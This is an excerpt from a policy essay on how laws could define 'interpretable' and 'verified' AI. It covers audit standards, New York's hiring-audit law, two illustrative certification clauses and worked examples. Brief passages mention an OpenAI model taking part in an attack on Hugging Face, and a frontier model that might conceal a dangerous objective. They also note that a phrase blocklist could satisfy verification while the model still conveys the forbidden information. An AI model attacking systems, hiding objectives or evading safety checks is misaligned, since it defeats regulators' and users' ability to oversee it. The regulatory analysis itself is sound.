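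|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | They help the intended users make decisions | Unclear, because it names no users | Yes for loan officers, less so for applicants |
| Complete | They leave out nothing likely to affect those decisions | No | Partly, since a test can miss rare behaviour |
| Reliable | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results | No | Yes, if the sample is large enough |
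| Neutral | They are free from bias | Not if the developer chooses the meaning | Yes, if the developer does not choose the panel |
| Understandable | The intended users can understand the result | No, since readers will take it in different ways | Yes, with a short explanation |

An explanation can also be irrelevant because the person needs something other than an explanation. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* gives the example of someone who doubts the result of a COVID test that analyses their voice. An account of the vocal features behind the result would be little use to this person, who would be better off with an ordinary test.

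ISAE 3000 presumes that criteria laid down in law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. If the law required only that a model be "interpretable", without defining the word, an auditor would have many reasons to think the criteria unsuitable. In that case the auditor should normally decline the work unless the law requires them to accept it. This rule binds members of the profession but not the many other firms that sell AI audits, so a vague statute could drive away the more careful auditors and leave the work to the rest.

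Reliability also depends on the sample size and on how close the model is to the pass mark. For the lender that approves 90% of its applicants and whose officers score a kappa of 0.61, a kappa measured from 200 predictions has a standard error of about 0.10. If the pass mark is 0.6, two honest auditors who each collected their own 200 predictions would reach opposite verdicts about half the time. If the true kappa were 0.75, they would disagree only about 6% of the time. A larger sample helps, but the verdict on a model very close to the mark will always depend partly on luck, as with any numerical limit.

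An auditor can also give different levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to give a positive opinion that the model meets the criteria. For the panel test, that might mean repeating the test and requiring a measured kappa of at least 0.74 from 200 predictions, so that chance is unlikely to explain the pass. Limited assurance involves less work, such as questioning the developer's staff and checking its figures for oddities. The auditor then reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the model fails. If a statute requires an "audit" without naming a level, the audit will usually provide only limited assurance, which is cheaper.

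A third kind of engagement, called agreed-upon procedures, may suit AI best for now. The auditor carries out specified steps and reports the findings without giving an opinion. If the auditor reports that "20 officers made 200 predictions, with a kappa of 0.61", the regulator decides whether that is good enough.

### New York's hiring audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and of each race or ethnicity, and divides it by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a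 ratio of 0.6.

The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to tell which tools the law covers. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, this includes a tool whose score counts for more than any other factor, but not one whose score counts the same as the other factors. Coverage therefore depends on how much weight recruiters give a score, which only the employer knows.

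Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates. They could not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law, because any of them might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. A regulator checking websites would face the same difficulty. In a companion study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people who worked on these audits. They found that the law left auditors, software vendors and employers to decide for themselves what counted as a covered tool and who counted as an independent auditor.

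The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years, which is unsurprising because candidates rarely know that software has screened them.

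The Comptroller's findings were only potential breaches, so they do not establish which team was right. But both teams were mostly checking whether employers had published certain documents, which is much easier to judge than whether people can understand a model. If official reviewers disagree this much about published documents, a legislature should not expect consistent verdicts on "interpretable" without a detailed procedure.

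### Access and cost

New York's auditors need only records of whom a tool selected. An auditor who wants mechanistic evidence, which comes from a model's internal computations, needs the weights or at least a way to run tests on them. Outside evaluators of frontier models have mostly been limited to sending the model questions. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is not enough. They also described ways for auditors to run tests on the weights without taking a copy, which would partly address companies' concern about theft.

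Questioning a model remotely also leaves the auditor unsure which model is answering. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) say that confirming such facts without direct access is an open problem. They warn that an assessor with incomplete information may wrongly find a system compliant because the missing facts would have shown a breach. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* assumed that qualified experts would be available to apply two public procurement checklists, but still found that more research was needed on what those experts could establish with limited access to a model and its data.

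Some audits will be expensive. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model took part. The investigation used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's website. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. An accountant could not normally accept a gift of that size from an audit client. Free use of a model is closer to access than to payment, but it still makes the investigator depend on the company for both the budget and the tool.

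That figure is a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary audit, such as a prediction test with a panel of loan officers. Marino and Lane cite estimates that complying with the whole AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system, and up to 17% of a system's total expense. They expect manual checks to become unworkable as systems change faster, because a system may change before an assessor finishes. They propose software that checks compliance continuously. Such software would need even more exact criteria than an auditor does, because it can't use professional judgement to fill gaps.

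### Is "interpretable" any worse than "reasonable"?

Defenders of leaving "interpretable" undefined can point out that courts apply open-ended terms every day, such as the "reasonable care" required of drivers. The US Supreme Court has accepted such terms even in criminal law. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), it allowed criminal prosecutions under a competition law that left businesses to guess which restraints of trade a jury would consider undue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that people's fate often depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree. On this view, judges would define "interpretable" case by case, as they did with "reasonable", and would keep the definition up to date without new legislation.

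The comparison is fair on constitutional validity but weaker on whether courts would reach consistent results. Jurors can judge a driver because most of them drive, and a surgeon because other surgeons testify about what competent surgeons do. Courts sometimes demand more than the usual practice, as when an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable in 1932 for having no working radios, although few tugs carried them. But those judges could see what a radio did and what it cost. Jurors have no comparable experience with neural networks, and experts have no settled practice to describe.

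The dispute would then depend on which experts the judge allowed to testify. Federal judges must exclude expert evidence based on unreliable methods, and they consider whether others have tested the method, what its error rate is and whether the field accepts it. An expert who had run a prediction test with a panel of loan officers could answer those questions well. One who relied on a sparse autoencoder would have to explain why versions with partly random components scored almost as high. Two judges could reasonably disagree about whether to admit that evidence, and so reach opposite results about the same model.

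"Reasonable" also normally describes a person's conduct, whereas "interpretable" describes a model, so a duty to take reasonable steps to understand a model would fit the analogy better. Under that duty, a court could fault a lender that never tried a simpler model or never checked its explanations. But a lender that took every reasonable step and still did not understand its model would have met the duty.

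The FTC's data security cases are a useful precedent because security practice was also unsettled when they began. The agency had settled 50 such cases by early 2014, which gave companies a rough idea of what it expected, and repeated breaches at the hotel company Wyndham made that case easy. The agency did worse when it used an open term as an instruction, ordering LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' data, to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme. An appeals court threw out the order in 2018 because it did not specify what LabMD had to do or give a court any way to decide whether LabMD had disobeyed. A licence that required a developer to "keep the model interpretable" would have the same defect.

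## What would a workable clause look like?

A law can avoid the defect in the LabMD order by stating who must understand a system, what they need to do with it, and which test decides whether they can. Official drafting manuals advise against putting all of this into a definition.

### What the drafting manuals advise

A definition should fix what a word means and leave duties and powers to other provisions. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* gives an example of what to avoid, a definition of "complaint" in a ship safety law that also forbade anyone to reveal who had complained, which a reader looking for duties could easily miss. *Minimize definitions*, a US government guide to plain language, adds that the Office of the Federal Register requires regulations to keep definitions separate from such rules. Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions* warns that defining an "approved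 container" as one the minister has approved does not replace a provision that lets the minister approve containers. A law that mentions "certified" models likewise needs a separate provision that gives someone the power to certify them.

The definition itself should contain only the object, the property and the audience or purpose. The other four parts of an enforceable definition are rules. This is consistent with Adams and colleagues' comparison of AI laws for Aspen Digital, which found that companion terms such as "deployer" and "high-risk system" often do more than the definition of AI to determine whom a law covers.

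The manuals also recommend keeping a defined word close to its ordinary meaning. Some statutes don't do this. Canada's Criminal Code defines "cattle" to include pigs and goats, and one US definition of "dead livestock" excludes slaughtered animals. The FRONTIER Act has a similar fault, because it uses "verified" to mean little more than "assessed". If a law needs a narrower meaning, Department of Justice Canada recommends adding a modifier, as in "full-time employee", and both "interpretable" and "verified" need one.

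### Two illustrative clauses

No legislature has proposed the clauses below. They are examples, and "the Authority" stands for whichever agency would enforce them.

**Clause A. Interpretable for a stated purpose**

1. A decision system is "interpretable for a stated purpose" if the readers named in its certificate can understand how it turns inputs into outputs well enough for the purpose named there.
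2. A "decision system" is a trained model or other scoring method, together with every component that affects the output on which someone acts.
3. For each use listed in the Schedule, the Authority shall make regulations that set a test method and pass mark for paragraph 1 and a minimum accuracy for the system. It shall publish them free of charge and review them every year.
4. The Authority shall certify a decision system for a listed use if the applicant proves that the system satisfies the regulations in force on the date of the application.
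5. A certificate lapses after three years. It lapses earlier if:
   - the holder adds a component or changes the type of model
   - any other change makes the outputs differ from those of the certified version by more than the regulations allow
   - the system performs materially worse in use than in the test, unless the holder proves that an exception in the regulations applies.
6. No one may use a decision system for a listed use without a certificate. This paragraph applies to a use from one year after the first regulations for that use take effect.
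7. In selling or advertising a decision system, no one may call it interpretable unless it has a certificate and the seller names the readers, the purpose and the date.

**Clause B. Verified as to a stated property**

1. A system is "verified as to a stated property" if a proof establishes that it has the property for every input in a stated set.
2. A "system" is a model's trained parameters and architecture, the arithmetic in which it runs, and every component that changes its inputs or outputs.
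3. The Authority shall publish free of charge, and review every year, a list of specifications and a list of programs that it accepts for checking proofs. Each specification shall address a named hazard and include a minimum level of performance.
4. The Authority shall certify a system if the applicant supplies a proof of a listed specification that an accepted program has checked, and shows that the product detects inputs outside the stated set and responds safely. An inconclusive result is not a proof.
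5. A certificate lapses if the holder changes any part of the system, or if anyone shows that an error in the proof or the checking program affects the result.
6. In a lawsuit over harm from a certified system, the court shall presume that the system had the stated property for inputs in the stated set, unless the claimant proves otherwise.
7. In selling or advertising a system, no one may call it verified unless it has a certificate and the seller names the property and the set of inputs.

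The table shows where each clause deals with the seven parts.

| Part | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Everything that affects the output (2) | Model, arithmetic and surrounding components (2) |
| Property | Readers understand how inputs become outputs (1) | A precise property holds (1) |
| Audience or purpose | Named in the certificate (1) | Control of a named hazard (3) |
| Test | Set by regulation for each use (3) | A proof that an accepted program has checked (4) |
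| Threshold | Pass mark in the regulations (3) | Every input in the set (1) |
| Who decides | The Authority (4) | The Authority (4) |
| Consequence | No listed use without a certificate (6) | A presumption in court (6) |

### Why the clauses are worded this way

Clause A states the outcome in the statute and leaves the test to regulations. The first regulations for lending might use the panel of 20 loan officers and a kappa of 0.6. If researchers later find that spotting faulty decisions is a better measure of understanding than predicting normal ones, the Authority can change the test without a new statute. Schuett and colleagues likewise advise choosing the level of detail separately for legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. Adams and colleagues explain that under California's SB 53, by contrast, the state's Department of Technology must review key definitions every year but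 can only recommend changes to the legislature.

The *Joint Practical Guide* advises drafters to refer only to texts that are clear and accessible to the public, and to think first about what later amendments to those texts would do. The Authority must therefore publish its tests free of charge, and clause A applies the regulations in force on the day the applicant submits its application, so a lender that applied in March can't fail because of a revision in April.

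Both clauses cover a system rather than a bare model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface. A Chinese court blamed the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, for the obscene material it produced because components they had built around the model had elicited it. A certificate for the model alone would not have covered that risk. Sun and colleagues wrote their working definition for neural networks, so clause A adds "or other scoring method" to include simpler tools.

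The applicant bears the burden of proof for certification under both clauses. If 200 predictions leave a lender's result in doubt, the lender gets no certificate, but it can collect more predictions. Clause B then shifts the burden in court by presuming that a certified system has the property. A worker injured by a certified machine would have to prove that it lacks the property, which is fair only if the court can order the company to hand over the proof and the system. The presumption covers only that property, so the worker could still argue that the specification was inadequate or that the company had installed the machine badly.

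The certificates lapse at different points because they rest on different evidence. Suppose the regulations for clause A allow updates to change the output in a total of 200 of 10,000 stored cases, or 2%. A first update that changes 150 leaves the certificate in force. If a second changes another 100, the total reaches 250 and the certificate lapses. Clause B allows no change to the weights or arithmetic, because a proof covers only the exact ones it was written for.

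The rule on public wording covers only selling and advertising. A wider ban would also apply to researchers and journalists who call a model interpretable, and in the United States it would invite a free speech challenge. Companies will dislike a label as long as "interpretable to hospital doctors for judging the severity of pneumonia, certified May 2028", but a shorter one would leave out the limits of what the Authority checked.

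### Three systems

The first system is CURB-65, a score doctors use to judge how severe a patient's pneumonia is. It gives one point each for confusion, high urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. The second is an imaginary neural network that reads a boiler's temperature and pressure and sets the burner's power. The third is a general-purpose assistant built on a frontier language model.

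| Element | CURB-65 | Boiler network | Frontier assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: readers and purpose | Pass | Pass | Fail, because there are too many to name |
| A: test and pass mark | Pass | Testable, and likely to pass with two inputs | Cannot be decided, because no method exists |
| B: specification | Pass for the arithmetic | Pass | Fail for deception, pass for trivial properties |
| B: set of inputs | Pass, with 32 combinations | Pass | Fail for "all dangerous requests" |
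| B: proof | Pass | Probably pass | Cannot be decided without a specification |

Under clause A, the readers for CURB-65 are hospital doctors and the purpose is judging the severity of pneumonia. Anyone who can add up five points can predict every score, so the panel would reach a kappa of about 1. The hospital would have to establish the minimum accuracy separately, from patient records.

The test's weakness is its cost, since it requires a panel of 20 doctors even for systems whose output a reader can calculate by hand. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists six requirements for a legal definition, one of which is that it must not include cases that don't need regulation. These systems are a clear example, so the regulations should accept a simple inspection for them.

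Clause B is also easy to apply. The five yes-or-no answers have 32 combinations, so an assessor can use 80 comparisons to prove that an extra danger sign never lowers the score. But nobody could prove that the score identifies every patient who will die, because that depends on the patients as well as the arithmetic.

If the hospital let a neural network decide from a doctor's notes whether a patient was confused, both certificates would lapse because the network would be a new component. They would lapse even if the score looked the same on the screen.

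Suppose the boiler network's sensors can report only temperatures from 20 to 200 °C and pressures from 0 to 12 bar. The listed specification requires burner power of at most 5% whenever the pressure is above 9 bar, and at least 50% whenever it is below 6 bar. Without the second requirement, a network that never lit the burner would pass.

Verifiers can probably settle this claim, since the best ones settled every aircraft collision avoidance problem in the 2026 competition. Few verifiers write out a proof that another program can check, but with only two inputs the developer can provide one by splitting the range of temperatures and pressures into small rectangles and listing them. A short program then recalculates the lowest and highest possible power for each rectangle.

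The proof does not show that 5% power is low enough to be safe. The Authority has to judge that when it lists the specification. The proof also does not protect against faulty readings. If a broken sensor reported 3 bar when the true pressure was 10, the network would turn the burner up, as the specification requires. The seller may therefore advertise only the property that the proof covers, and may not call the boiler "verified safe".

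For clause A, the readers are boiler operators who need to know when to switch the burner off by hand. Because the network has only two inputs, the manufacturer can print a chart of the power setting for every temperature and pressure, and operators would probably pass a prediction test with it. If the network had 30 sensors, no such chart would be possible, and operators might fail the test even though the network still had a valid proof.

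**The frontier assistant.** A developer applying under clause A could not name all the readers and purposes of an assistant that writes code, answers medical questions and searches the web. Nor could regulations yet set a convincing test for so many uses. Paragraph 6 takes effect only after a test exists, so the developer could keep selling the assistant, but could not advertise it as interpretable.

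That depends on the one sentence that delays paragraph 6. If the legislature deleted it and added general assistance to the Schedule, the clause would ban every frontier assistant until somebody invented a test. A drafter should therefore state in the text what happens when no adequate method exists, which the FRONTIER Act fails to do.

Clause A does apply when somebody uses the assistant for a narrow task on the list. If judging the severity of pneumonia is on the list, a hospital that pastes notes into the assistant and asks for a score from 0 to 5 needs a certificate. The hospital can run the panel test, which the assistant could pass or fail. It would also need a contract that bars the supplier from changing the model without notice, because otherwise it could not tell whether its certificate had lapsed.

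Under clause B, "never deceives the user" fails because nobody has written a specification for it. "Refuses every request for help with a biological weapon" also fails, because nobody can state precisely which inputs count as such requests. The developer could, however, add an ordinary program that blocks any reply containing one of 500 forbidden phrases. A proof about that program would make the whole system "verified" as to those phrases, even though the model could express the same information in other words. The definition alone would allow this, so the developer would get a certificate unless the Authority, which controls the list, refused to add a specification that does so little about the hazard.

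Clause B also falls short on two of Schuett's other requirements. A definition should be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge, and the clause's references to proofs and architecture make that difficult. It should also be practicable, meaning that people can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have, but an official who sees only the finished boiler has neither the weights nor the proof. Schuett bases understandability on constitutional principles but treats practicability as good legislative practice, so a court is more likely to be troubled by the first weakness than the second.

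### A tiered scale

A law could grade systems instead of giving them a yes-or-no label, as IEEE 7001 does for transparency. That standard has separate levels for five groups of stakeholders, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) proposes an alternative that does not divide its requirements by stakeholder, on the grounds that the groups are not clearly distinct. Separate grades for each group are probably better for legal purposes, because an average could hide that engineers understand a lending model and refused applicants do not.

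Tiers let the law set stricter requirements for more dangerous uses. US biosafety guidance, which Schuett and colleagues describe, sets levels for biological agents and containment measures for each level. An AI law could similarly require a high grade for a model that decides who gets intensive care and a low grade for one that sorts complaints. A developer that just missed the top grade would still get some credit for its work, but would get none under clause A.

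But every extra grade adds another boundary to argue about. Suppose the grades change at a kappa of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the standard error is 0.10. Any system with a true kappa between 0.3 and 0.9 is within one standard error of a boundary, so a second test could easily give it a different grade. That matters less if neighbouring grades have similar consequences. A single scale also can't rank the boiler network with 30 sensors, because it has a strong proof but its operators don't understand it.

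### Disclosure without a pass mark

A disclosure law would require developers to publish their evidence and let buyers, journalists and regulators judge it. Nobody would have to decide whether 0.6 is enough, and a frontier developer could comply today by reporting that it has little evidence. Such a law could also give an agency the records it would need to set a sensible pass mark later.

The legislature would still have to specify what to disclose. A lender could truthfully publish that its loan officers predict 93% of decisions without mentioning that guessing would do almost as well. A useful form would require the score that guessing would achieve, the number of predictions and the results of any earlier tests. It would also need a rule on trade secrets, and the one in SB 813 for verification organisations would work for developers too. It allows an organisation to redact trade secrets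 from its annual report, but the organisation must justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years.

The main drawback is that officials could not refuse a system for poor evidence. Adams and colleagues raise a related doubt about SB 53. Its supporters hope that companies will manage risks better if they must publish how they do it. But if the required documents are too vague or narrow, or if the agency lacks the resources to enforce the law, companies can comply without changing what they do. New York's hiring audits, which have no minimum score either, give some reason to share that doubt.

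### Leaving the words out

The last chapter of the Aspen Digital handbook recommends considering whether a law needs to define AI at all. Discrimination, unsafe products and deception are older than AI, and a law can prohibit them directly. The handbook also warns that definitions can tie a law to the technology of its time. Early US telecommunications law assumed that calls travelled over dedicated circuits, so networks that sent data in packets were hard to classify when they appeared. Schuett reaches a similar conclusion and would define the scope of AI laws by the risks that legislators want to reduce.

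The same reasoning applies to "interpretable" and "verified". A legislature could require lenders to give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons, and require boiler makers to keep the pressure below a fixed limit. A lender could then use any model that let it give such reasons. Neither word would appear in the law, so developers would have no label to game and courts would not have to settle the words' contested meanings.

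This works best when people can detect the harm and somebody can put it right. For example, an applicant can challenge a wrong reason, and an inspector can measure pressure. It works much less well for a frontier model that might conceal a dangerous objective, because the first clear evidence could be a catastrophe, and a lawsuit afterwards would be little help. A law that didn't mention interpretability would also give developers less reason to pay for research into how their models work. Sellers could still advertise their products as "interpretable" or "verified", subject only to general consumer law.
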